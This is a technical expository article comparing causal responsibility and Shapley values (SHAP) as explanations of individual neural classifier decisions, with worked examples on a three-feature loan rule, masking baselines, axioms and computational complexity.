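# Causal responsibility and Shapley values as explanations of neural classifiers

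## What both methods ask of a classifier

A neural classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Causal responsibility and Shapley values are two ways of scoring how much each part of the input mattered to that assignment. If a network labels a photograph "ladybug", either method gives each region of the photograph a score, and a person can colour the regions by score to check whether the label depends on the insect or on the leaf behind it. Responsibility comes from the theory of causation, where the problem is to identify which of several events caused an outcome, and Shapley values come from game theory, where the problem is to split a team's winnings fairly. Both methods alter part of the input, run the classifier on the altered copy, and compare the result with the original one.

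### One decision of an opaque program

The final layer of a neural classifier computes a score for each class, and most networks rescale these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A photograph might get 0.83 for "ladybug", 0.06 for "leaf beetle" and much smaller values for every other class. The class with the highest score is the top class, which is what people usually mean by the network's decision.

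A neural network learns to classify images without anyone writing the rules. A training algorithm adjusts the network's coefficients until the outputs fit a large collection of labelled examples, and it is then hard to retrace how the layers turn pixel data into a class. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give this difficulty as the source of the demand for explanations. They write that a good explanation can raise a user's confidence in the result, and that one that makes no sense may point to a fault in the system. But a faithful explanation of an odd network may look odd too, so looking sensible to a person is a poor test of whether an explanation is right. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, noted that the field had no agreed meaning of interpretability and no benchmark for it.

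Both scores, as used here, give local explanations, which means they explain a single decision. Bertossi and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that uses a classifier to grant or refuse loans. A customer whose application failed needs a local explanation of why, for instance that her credit history showed too many inquiries in the last seven days. A developer or auditor who wants to understand the classifier as a whole needs a global explanation instead. Both scores are also post hoc, because they explain a finished network that was not designed to be explainable.

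The definitions of responsibility and Shapley values require only black-box access to a classifier. This means that the person explaining a decision can feed the classifier inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see its coefficients, architecture or internal signals. Some ways of estimating Shapley values do use the inside of the network to save time. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) starts from the strictest case, in which a proprietary system returns only the top class, without any scores.

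### Features, masking and queries

A feature is one part of the input that receives its own score. In a table it is a column, such as age or income. In an image it can be a single pixel, but images have many pixels and changing one rarely affects the output, so most methods use superpixels, which are groups of pixels treated as one feature. LIME, a widely used explanation method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, uses a separate program to group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, intensity or texture. ReX, a responsibility-based tool built by Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, cuts the image into four rectangles at random and then subdivides the ones that matter. Both ways of grouping limit how precise the explanation can be, since a superpixel that covers both an insect and part of a leaf gets one score for the two.

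Most classifiers need a complete input, so an explanation method cannot simply remove a feature to measure what it contributes. A network built for twelve columns will not run on eleven, and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, cannot skip over a hole. The method instead replaces the feature's value, which is called masking, and the new value is called the baseline. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) collects the replacements then in use. Some methods insert zeros, which in an image usually means black. Others insert a default such as grey or the mean of the dataset, or extend the neighbouring pixels over the gap. Some blur the region, although this leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains in the picture. Still others draw the missing values from other examples in the data and average the classifier's output over many draws.

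None of these choices is obviously right. People often use black because values near zero seem neutral in a simple model, but zero is hardly a neutral blood pressure, and a black square in a photograph is still a visible feature.

A coalition is the set of features that keep their original values. The term comes from game theory, where it means the players who take part. A query is one run of the classifier on an altered copy of the input. Suppose a photograph of a ladybug is divided into four superpixels, one for each quarter. Keeping the upper left and lower right quarters and blacking out the other two gives a coalition of two features. Running the network on this altered image is one query, which might show that the probability of "ladybug" falls from 0.83 to 0.40, or that the top class stays the same. Four superpixels allow 16 coalitions, including the full image and the fully black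 one. Twenty allow 1,048,576, so practical versions of both methods examine only some of the coalitions or refine the grouping in stages.

Covert and colleagues found that 26 published explanation methods, including SHAP, fit this scheme, and that three choices specify each one: how it removes features, which model output it examines, and how it summarizes the results into a score. Responsibility scores are not on their list, but they fit the scheme too. In the formal model behind ReX, each pixel has a variable that equals 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if the method masks it. A single output variable records whether the top class is still the original one. Setting the pixel variables therefore amounts to choosing a coalition, and the output variable gives the result of querying the classifier on it.

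Responsibility does not have to use one fixed baseline. The loan score of Bertossi and colleagues uses other values that a column can take. In their example, a 30-year-old applicant would still be rejected if she had no recent credit inquiries, but would be approved if she were also 35. Replacing her age with 35 differs from blanking it out, but both involve running the classifier on a hypothetical applicant and comparing the outcome with the real one.

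### A minimum and an average

Computing a feature's responsibility means searching for the smallest change that matters, whereas its Shapley value is an average over all changes. The search finds how few other features must change before the decision depends on this one or, in the version that ReX uses, how small a set containing this feature can restore the decision when everything else is masked. The fewer features it takes, the higher the score, and larger sets don't affect it. The Shapley value is a weighted mean of how far the output moves when this feature joins each coalition of the other features, including many coalitions that nobody would pick as a natural comparison with the real input. The two methods also usually examine different outputs. Shapley values for classifiers normally use the probability of a class, so a drop from 0.83 to 0.60 affects them even if "ladybug" remains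 the top class, while responsibility in its basic form depends only on whether the decision changes.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value, the older of the two ideas, in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Statisticians were applying it to regression models by 2001. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave it the form and name that most practitioners now know, SHAP. They showed that six existing explanation methods shared one form, and argued that Shapley values were the only scores of that form with a certain set of desirable properties.

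The other line begins with the idea, which goes back at least to Hume, that an effect would not have happened without its cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned this into a mathematical definition of an actual cause in the early 2000s. They revised it more than once, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an original, an updated and a modified version. Under all of them, an event either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added degrees of responsibility, because a voter seems less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) dates that extension to 2004. One of its early uses was checking whether software and hardware designs meet their specifications. It was applied to classifiers only around 2020, when Bertossi and colleagues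 used it on financial tables and Sun and colleagues published a related explainer for images, part of which ReX later adopted.

The two lines of research partly overlap. Baier and colleagues describe work in software verification that uses the Shapley value as a measure of responsibility, so "responsibility" in that literature does not always mean Chockler and Halpern's score.

### Why masked inputs look strange to a network

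A network produces class scores for any input of the right shape, but its training does nothing to make those scores meaningful when the input is unlike the training data. Such inputs are off-distribution (also called out-of-distribution or off-manifold, the manifold being the thin region of input space where real data lie). Masking easily produces them. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, observe that many common ways of computing Shapley values depend on running the model on such inputs. Computing responsibility also involves them. The explanations that ReX extracts average 3 to 5 per cent of the image, and confirming that such a fragment is sufficient requires a query with the remaining 95 per cent or more masked.

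In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, a photograph of a flatworm, which it labelled correctly. When they blacked out scattered square patches, the label changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they chose. The network seems to have classified the pattern of black squares, which does look something like a crossword, instead of the worm that was still partly visible. The wrong labels appeared even when the blacked-out patches were the least important ones. A vision transformer, however, which processes an image as a set of separate patches and can run with some of them left out altogether, labelled the same picture "flatworm" or "sea slug".

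In a table the problem is easier to miss, because each value can look ordinary on its own. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a network to tell whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, was older or younger than the median age. Its features included four weights and three lengths, which all increase together as the animal grows. If we keep the length of a large abalone but fill in the weight of a small one, both numbers occur in the data, but no animal has them together. More generally, Frye and colleagues note that if *d* hidden factors determine *n* features, real data satisfy *n* − *d* equations, and a splice of two data points will normally break some of them. If body size alone fixed all seven measurements, there would be six equations to break. Drawing the weight from animals of similar length avoids these impossible combinations,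 but then someone has to estimate which weights go with which lengths, and the corresponding task for an image is very hard.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues consider a partly covered image a valid input because objects block one another in real photographs. They treat pixels as causally independent because covering one does not change the value of the others, though they grant that pixels are strongly correlated. Causal independence justifies changing one pixel while holding the others fixed, but it does not guarantee that the network has learned anything useful about the resulting image.

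### A classifier with three features

A classifier small enough to write out in full makes it possible to follow both scores by hand. Let it have three features, each equal to 0 or 1, and let its output be

f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3).

As a loan rule, this might mean that a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor (x1), and also anyone who has both a steady job (x2) and savings (x3). The applicant has all three, so the input is (1,1,1) and the output is 1, approval. With 0 as the baseline, masking a feature sets it to 0. Three features allow eight coalitions, and these are all the queries there are:

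| Features that keep their value | Input to the classifier | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | (1,1,1) | 1 |
| x1, x2 | (1,1,0) | 1 |
| x1, x3 | (1,0,1) | 1 |
| x2, x3 | (0,1,1) | 1 |
| x1 | (1,0,0) | 1 |
| x2 | (0,1,0) | 0 |
| x3 | (0,0,1) | 0 |
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 |

Because the rule is explicit, every row has a clear meaning. A network trained to imitate the rule would be less dependable. Suppose that in the bank's past records, people had savings exactly when they had a steady job. Then the four rows in which x2 and x3 differ would be off-distribution, and the network's outputs there could be anything.

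For this input, masking one feature at a time does not show which features the approval depended on. The output is still 1 in the second, third and fourth rows, so the applicant could have lost any one of her guarantor, her job or her savings and still have got the loan. The output drops to 0 only when x1 is masked together with at least one other feature.

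## How causal responsibility is defined

None of the loan applicant's three features was necessary on its own for her approval, yet at least one of them seems to have mattered. Philosophers and lawyers faced the same problem in identifying causes long before it arose in explaining classifiers, and causal responsibility developed from one solution to it.

### Structural equations and the but-for test

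Halpern and Pearl describe a situation by a list of variables, some of which determine others. Halpern (2015) uses a forest fire as an example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. A structural equation computes a variable from the others. If the fire needs both lightning and a match, for example, the equation is FF = L AND MD. Exogenous variables represent the factors outside the model that determine the lightning and the arsonist's decision, and a choice of values for these variables is called a context. The equations contain no loops, so a context fixes the value of every other variable.

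The equations run only from cause to effect. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and can affect only the variables downstream of it. If we force FF to 0, say by sending in water bombers, the lightning has still struck. Merely learning that there was no fire, by contrast, would be evidence that the lightning or the match was missing.

An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This is the simplest test for a cause and a standard one in law. Applying it in a structural model means setting the event's variable to another value and recomputing the outcome. If the fire needs both lightning and a match, each is a but-for cause. If either is enough (FF = L OR MD) and both occur, neither is a but-for cause, because the other would still start the fire. The loan rule f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) has the same redundancy for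 an applicant with all three features, so none of them is a but-for cause of her approval.

### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Halpern's 2015 definition applies the but-for test to sets of variables, and allows us to hold other parts of the situation fixed during the test. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a model M and a context u, if three conditions hold:

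- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: For some set W of variables, whose actual values are w, and some alternative values x′, changing X to x′ while holding W at w makes φ false. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

⊨ means that the formula on its right is true in the model and context on its left. Square brackets contain an intervention, and ¬ means "not". AC3 requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause.

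Because a cause can be a set, the definition can handle the fire with two sufficient causes. The forest is saved only if both the lightning and the match are removed, so the actual cause is the pair L = 1 and MD = 1. Each member of the pair is "part of a cause", which Halpern observes is often what people mean by a cause in ordinary speech.

Holding W fixed handles a different kind of case, in which one event causes the outcome before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers hadn't. Most people call Suzy's throw the cause, not Billy's, although cancelling either throw alone would not have saved the bottle. Halpern's model has a variable for each throw and one for each hit, and Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. In the actual context, Billy's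 rock doesn't hit. If we hold that fact fixed and cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw satisfies AC2. Billy's throw does not satisfy AC2 for any choice of W, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

Two earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, also let W take values that it did not actually have. Lightning alone then counts as a cause of the fire, since the fire would depend on it if nobody dropped a match. These versions need extra conditions to limit which hypothetical cases count, and the 2001 conditions were too weak. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, C does, and the prisoner dies. The 2001 version makes A's loading a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if B had shot and C had not, but the 2005 and 2015 versions don't.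 Halpern shows that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both older ones, but the converse fails in examples like this one. He offers no proof that his 2015 version is the right one and doubts that such a proof is possible. He argues for it on the grounds that it is simpler, handles the standard examples and takes less computation to check.

### Degrees of responsibility, and blame

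Chockler and Halpern turned this yes-or-no notion of a cause into a score based on *k*, the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. The degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), or 0 if the event is not a cause. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1, because each could have reversed the result alone. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice was decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 1001–0 election, each has 1/501.

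The score therefore measures redundancy. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to assess fault tolerance, because a system can survive any two simultaneous failures if no component's responsibility exceeds 1/3. The causes' scores do not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 6 for the six voters in the close election and to 11/6 for the eleven in the landslide. The formula is partly a convention, since any function that falls as *k* rises would rank the causes in the same order. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often rejects the formula's premise that a wrongdoer's responsibility shrinks when somebody else also caused the injury.

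Their 2004 paper builds on the 2001 definition of a cause. Under that definition, the man who loaded the unused gun has a responsibility of 1/3, because two changes are needed (B shoots and C holds fire), while the later definitions give him 0. Halpern's book *Actual Causality* gives a formula for the 2015 definition, which Chockler and colleagues restate as 1/(|X| + |W|), where X is the cause, W is the set of variables held fixed, and their combined size is as small as possible. Both formulas give the same result for the landslide, where X consists of six voters and W is empty. For Suzy's throw, the 2004 formula can give 1, because holding Billy's miss fixed does not count as a change, but the book's formula counts the held variable and gives 1/2.

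Both formulas assume full knowledge of the facts and the equations. For cases of uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, which is the average responsibility across the situations an agent considers possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. If one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman who holds it has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10. We need only responsibility to explain one decision of a classifier, because we know the input and can run the classifier on any altered copy of it.

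### A classifier as a causal model of depth two

The formal model behind ReX is a two-layer causal model. The context sets each mask variable directly to 0 or 1, and the mask variables determine the single output variable O. The equation for O represents the whole network, however many layers it has, because a black-box method has access only to the network's input and output. For the loan rule, the equation is O = V1 OR (V2 AND V3), where V1 to V3 are the mask variables of x1 to x3. The actual context is (1,1,1).

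This model assumes that the features are causally independent. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern define this to mean that setting any of them leaves the others unchanged in every context. Causally independent features can still be correlated. Chockler and colleagues consider the assumption accurate for images, but they make an exception for models that are supposed to learn causes as well as correlations, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts and then classify from those.

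Independence is harder to justify for tabular data. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, call it an approximation for such data and warn that it may give inaccurate results. A person who loses her job will often run down her savings, but the model sets x2 to 0 and leaves x3 at 1. The model describes how the bank's program reacts to an edited application form, and researchers disagree about whether such edits can explain a real decision.

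Independence makes the definition of a cause much simpler. Suppose changing the features in X while holding the features in W at their actual values alters the decision. Since no feature responds to any other, the features in W would have kept those values anyway, so W can be empty. An actual cause of a decision is then a minimal set of features whose joint change alters it, and the book's formula becomes 1 divided by the number of features in the set. Baier and colleagues describe the same simplification in software verification, where researchers have used flat models with one variable for each state of a program.

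A method that scores features one at a time needs conditions for a single feature. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues say that a feature X is a singleton cause of the output O, which in the earlier terms makes it part of a cause, if there is a set W of other features that meets these conditions:

- SC1: X is not in W.
- SC2a: Changing any part of W, or all of it, leaves O as it was.
- SC2b: Changing X together with all of W changes O.
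- SC3: W is minimal among the sets that satisfy these conditions.

W is the witness for X, and it can be empty. Halpern's 2015 paper uses "witness" differently, for variables that stay at their actual values, whereas the variables in W change. SC2a ensures that changing W alone does not change the outcome, and SC3 ensures that W contains no unnecessary variables. Together, these conditions make X and its witness one of the minimal sets described in the previous paragraph. Responsibility is again 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is now the size of the smallest witness.

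For the applicant's savings, x3, the set {x1} is a witness because masking the guarantor alone leaves the approval in place, but masking the guarantor and the savings together removes it. The set {x1, x2} is not a witness because masking the guarantor and the job already removes the approval, which violates SC2a. A feature that the rule ignores, such as the applicant's favourite colour, would have no witness and a score of 0. This definition assumes that each feature has only two states and must be extended for features with more.

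Because W is always empty in AC2, the part of the theory that separates Suzy from Billy has no effect. The remaining definition concerns minimal sets, and other fields reached it in other ways. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, compares it with a classic method for finding faults in circuits, which looks for minimal sets of components whose failure would be consistent with the circuit's behaviour. In the class of circuit models he considers, a component is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to such a set, and its witness, which he calls a contingency set, is the rest of that set. Very little of the theory of causation is left in the classifier model. This weakens the suggestion that a responsibility-based tool is better founded than its rivals because it rests on such a theory, though it is not an objection to the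 score itself.

### Undoing a decision and restoring it

The score defined so far, counterfactual responsibility, is based on what changes to the real input would undo the decision. Chockler and colleagues define a second score based on what would restore the decision, starting from a fully masked input. They call a set of features an explanation if it is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that unmasking only those features restores the original class and unmasking any smaller part of the set does not. A feature's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no such set does.

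Both scores are responsibility in Halpern's sense, applied to different events. Counterfactual responsibility measures how far the visible features caused the class to appear. For sufficient responsibility, the actual situation is a fully masked input that has lost its class, and the score measures how far each mask caused the loss. Chockler and colleagues prove this equivalence for cases where the fully masked input has a different class from the original. If the class is the same, the empty set is sufficient, and every feature gets a sufficient responsibility of 0.

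The smallest possible examples show that the two scores can give opposite results. The third row of the table is the loan applicant.

| Rule and input | Minimal sets whose masking undoes the decision | Minimal sufficient sets | Counterfactual responsibility | Sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 at (1,1) | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x1 OR x2 at (1,1) | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
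| x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1) | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} | {x1}, {x2, x3} | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

Under the AND rule, both features are necessary, so either one can undo the decision alone, but neither can restore it alone. The OR rule reverses this. With *n* features, each feature scores 1 for undoing the decision and 1/*n* for restoring it under AND, and 1/*n* and 1 under OR.

For the loan applicant, counterfactual responsibility gives the guarantor and the savings the same score. Undoing the approval requires removing the guarantor and either the job or the savings, so each feature has to be removed together with exactly one other. The guarantor belongs to both minimal sets in the second column and the savings to only one, but the score depends on the size of the smallest set containing the feature, not on the number of such sets. Sufficient responsibility ranks the guarantor first,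 because a guarantor alone would have secured the loan, while the job and the savings are sufficient only together. An applicant needs the first score to learn what she could lose and still be approved, and the second to learn what would have been enough.

In the election example, sufficient responsibility does not distinguish a close result from a landslide, which was the reason for introducing degrees of responsibility. If masking a vote means giving it to the other candidate, six votes are enough to restore the victory whether the real result was 6–5 or 11–0, so every winning voter has a sufficient responsibility of 1/6 in both cases.

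The scores can also differ on whether a feature matters at all. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a guarantor, but an applicant with a recent default must also supply a letter explaining it. One applicant has a guarantor, a recent default and a letter. Removing only the letter reverses the approval, so the letter's counterfactual responsibility is 1. But if we start from an empty form and restore only the guarantor, the bank approves her without the letter, because masking the other features also removed the default, which counted against her. The guarantor is therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and the letter's sufficient responsibility is 0.

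The second score thus depends heavily on the baseline, because a set of pixels counts as sufficient if it restores the class when the other pixels are masked in one particular way. A stricter definition, close to the one used by the explanation tool Anchors, would require the class to stay the same whatever values the other pixels took. Chockler and colleagues rejected the stricter definition because they found that it gives much less intuitive results for images.

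In Halpern's general theory, an explanation must be sufficient for the outcome, and at least one of its members must also be part of an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern prove that the second requirement holds automatically for the stricter kind of sufficiency if the features are causally independent, the context can set them to any values, the outcome depends on nothing else, and some setting of them changes the outcome. The requirement can fail when one variable depends on another. Suppose a lamp is on if switch A or switch B is on, and A always copies B unless someone intervenes. When both are on, A is sufficient for the light, but B is the cause, because turning off B also turns off A, while turning off A leaves B on and the lamp lit.

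### What exact scores cost to compute

Computing either score by exhaustive search requires querying the classifier on every coalition, and each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. The complexity results show that no method is likely to avoid this kind of growth for every classifier.

A single query shows whether a proposed minimal sufficient set restores the class. Confirming that the set is minimal is harder, because we have to rule out every smaller subset, and a set of 30 features has more than a billion of them. If unmasking a feature could never remove the class, we would only need to test leaving out each of the 30 features in turn, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network. Chockler and colleagues prove that this checking problem is co-NP-complete. Problems in co-NP are those where a "no" answer has a short proof, in this case a smaller subset that already restores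 the class. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of them.

The proof turns an arbitrary logical formula into a classifier that outputs 1 if either the formula is true or all the features are visible, but not both. If no assignment makes the formula true, only the full set of features restores the class, so that set is minimal. If some assignment makes it true, either a smaller set also restores the class or the full set fails to. A fast way to check minimality would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable, which is a standard hard problem.

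The flat, depth-two model makes checking a little easier. Halpern shows that checking an actual cause in general causal models is D^P-complete, which means that it combines a problem where a "yes" has a short proof (the class NP) with one where a "no" has a short proof (coNP). The check is NP-complete even for a cause with a single variable. In the depth-two model, checking whether a single feature is a minimal sufficient set takes two queries, one with only that feature visible and one with everything masked.

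Computing the degree of sufficient responsibility is harder than checking one set, because we have to find the smallest. Chockler and colleagues state that the problem is complete for the class FP^NP[log n]. This class contains whatever a program can compute in polynomial time with the help of an imaginary device that solves any NP problem in one step, if the number of questions it puts to the device grows only with the logarithm of the input size. The program would search for the smallest size by halving the range of possible sizes with each question, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 16 questions, each of them a problem with no known efficient solution.

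They give only an outline of this proof, and it suits finding the smallest sufficient set in the whole image better than computing one pixel's score. That score depends on the smallest *minimal* sufficient set containing the pixel, so the computation must also check that none of that set's smaller subsets is sufficient. An NP oracle may not be enough for that, so the true complexity could be higher than stated, but not lower. Bertossi notes that counterfactual responsibility is also intractable, even when every feature has only two values.

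Responsibility is easy to compute in some special cases. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues give an exact algorithm for counterfactual responsibility in formulas where each variable occurs only once, and its running time is proportional to the length of the formula. The loan rule is such a formula. The algorithm first computes how many features must change to flip each gate. The AND gate is on because x2 and x3 are both 1, so one change turns it off. The OR gate needs two changes because both of its inputs are on. The algorithm then counts, for each feature, the changes needed elsewhere before the decision depends on that feature. For x1, one change is needed to turn off the AND gate. For x2 and x3, changing x1 is enough. Every feature therefore has a smallest witness of size 1 and a score of 1/2, which agrees with the table. Trained networks don't come with such a formula, so practical tools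 approximate responsibility. ReX does this by scoring large superpixels before small ones.

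## How Shapley values and SHAP are defined and estimated

Unlike responsibility, a Shapley value depends on every coalition, so its definition must include a weight for each one. The weights are easiest to understand if we imagine adding the features one at a time.

### An average over orderings

Suppose we mask every feature of an input and then restore the features one at a time, in some order, until the original input is complete. Each feature's contribution is the change in the output when we restore it. Its Shapley value is its mean contribution over all possible orderings:

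φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here *n* is the number of features, the sum runs over all *n*! orderings, and P is the set of features that come before feature *i* in the ordering. The value function v assigns a number to each coalition. For the loan applicant, v(S) is the output of the rule x1 OR (x2 AND x3) on coalition S, with 0 as the baseline. Three features have six orderings:

| Order of arrival | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Contribution of x3 |
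|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In each ordering, the output rises from 0 to 1 once, and the feature whose addition causes the rise is credited with the whole contribution. That feature is the guarantor in four of the six orderings. It is the job in only one, where the savings are added before the job and the guarantor after it.

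Many orderings involve the same coalition. If the members of S come before feature *i*, they can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the remaining features can follow in (*n* − |S| − 1)! orders. Grouping the orderings in this way gives the form of the formula that most papers print:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum now runs over all coalitions S that do not contain *i*. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution to S, and the first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before *i* in a random ordering. With three features, this probability is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. The guarantor changes the output when it joins the empty coalition, the job alone or the savings alone, so its score is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3.

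The coalitions of each size share a total weight of 1/*n* equally. With 20 features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20, and the 92,378 coalitions of nine other features share the same amount. The coalition of all the other features also has a weight of 1/20. Its term provides a small link to responsibility because it compares the real input with a copy in which only one feature has changed. Bertossi and colleagues show that this term equals 1/*n* times the average effect of changing that feature alone, and their responsibility score starts from that average effect. The rest of the Shapley value has no counterpart in their score.

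### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies the following four axioms. N is the set of all features and ∅ is the empty coalition.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). If a network gives "ladybug" a probability of 0.83 for the photograph and 0.02 for a black image, the superpixels' scores add up to 0.81.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition of the others get the same score.
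- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets a score of 0.
- Additivity: if we add two value functions together, each feature's score is the sum of its two separate scores. We can therefore explain two networks whose outputs a program adds up by explaining each one and adding the results.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines why no other formula satisfies the null-player, symmetry, efficiency and additivity properties. If a value function is 1 when every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise, features outside T are null players and get 0, and by symmetry and efficiency the members of T get 1/|T| each. Every other value function is a constant plus a weighted sum of such functions, so additivity (extended to weighted sums) determines its scores too. The loan rule, for example, equals x1 + x2x3 − x1x2x3. The guarantor gets 1 from the first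 term and −1/3 from the third, for a total of 2/3. The job gets 1/2 from the second term and −1/3 from the third, for a total of 1/6.

Responsibility satisfies symmetry and the null player axiom but not efficiency or additivity. The applicant's three counterfactual scores add up to 3/2 and her sufficient scores to 2, although the output changes by only 1. Two small loan rules show that additivity fails. The first approves people who have both a job and savings, the second approves people who have exactly one of them, and the sum of their outputs is the rule "job OR savings". For someone with both, each feature's Shapley value is 1/2 under the first rule, 0 under the second and 1/2 under the sum, as additivity requires. In that order, each feature's counterfactual responsibility is 1, 1 and 1/2, and its sufficient responsibility is 1/2, 0 and 1.

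How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. Efficiency is essential for dividing up a quantity, but a measure of redundancy has no fixed total to divide. Additivity is natural for a company whose profit comes from two contracts, but harder to justify for a network whose output nobody wants to break into a sum. Dropping efficiency allows other scores, such as the Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally. For the loan applicant, the Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4.

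Unlike responsibility, Shapley values can be negative. A superpixel that makes the network less confident of "ladybug" in most coalitions gets a score below 0, which offsets some of the positive scores in the total.

Lundberg and Lee replaced additivity with a property they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition grows or stays the same, the feature's score must not fall. They also asked people to divide credit in two simple games. In one, three men won $5 because the best scorer had answered five questions correctly. The second had answered four and the third none, so the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In both games, people's most common answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the scores from LIME or from DeepLIFT, another explanation method. This is some evidence that people find the division reasonable when they know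 the rules of the game, but it does not test whether the scores help them understand a network.

The scores also depend on how we divide the input into features. If the bank's form merged job and savings into one entry, the rule would be "guarantor OR merged entry", and the guarantor's score would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 although the bank's decisions had not changed. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) construct a similar case in which dropping an exact duplicate of one column changes the scores of the others. Redrawing the boundary of one superpixel in an image can therefore change the scores of superpixels elsewhere.

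### Three value functions

The axioms determine how to turn a value function into scores, but they don't define the classifier's output "without" a feature. The three standard definitions of this output give three versions of the Shapley value. Below, x is the real input, x_S is the part of x containing the features in a coalition S, and R is the set of remaining features.

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R), where b is one fixed baseline input.
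- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z_R)], where Z is a random example from the data, drawn without regard to x_S, and E means the average over such draws.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S], the average output over inputs X that share the kept values and follow the distribution of real data.

The interventional and conditional versions agree if the features are statistically independent, but otherwise generally differ. Suppose half the bank's customers have a guarantor and, independently, half have both a job and savings while the other half have neither. Three quarters of customers are then eligible for a loan, so the applicant's scores must add up to 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 in either version.

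Her interventional scores are 1/6, 1/24 and 1/24, a quarter of the baseline scores. By additivity, they are the average of the scores she would get with each customer in turn as the baseline. Only the quarter of customers who have nothing contribute nonzero scores to this average, because every mixture of our applicant with one of the others still gets the loan.

Her conditional scores are 1/12 each. If we learn that she has a job, we also know that she has savings, so the expected output rises to 1 immediately, as it does when we learn that she has a guarantor.

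Now suppose the bank simplifies its rule to "guarantor OR job". Every real customer gets the same decision as before. The interventional score of savings drops to 0 because the new rule ignores them, but the conditional score stays at 1/12. A feature that the classifier never uses can have a nonzero conditional score because it correlates with one that the classifier does use. Some researchers want a bank's use of a proxy for race to show up in the scores, and others think that a score should be 0 if changing the feature has no effect. Kumar and colleagues call this the indirect influence debate.

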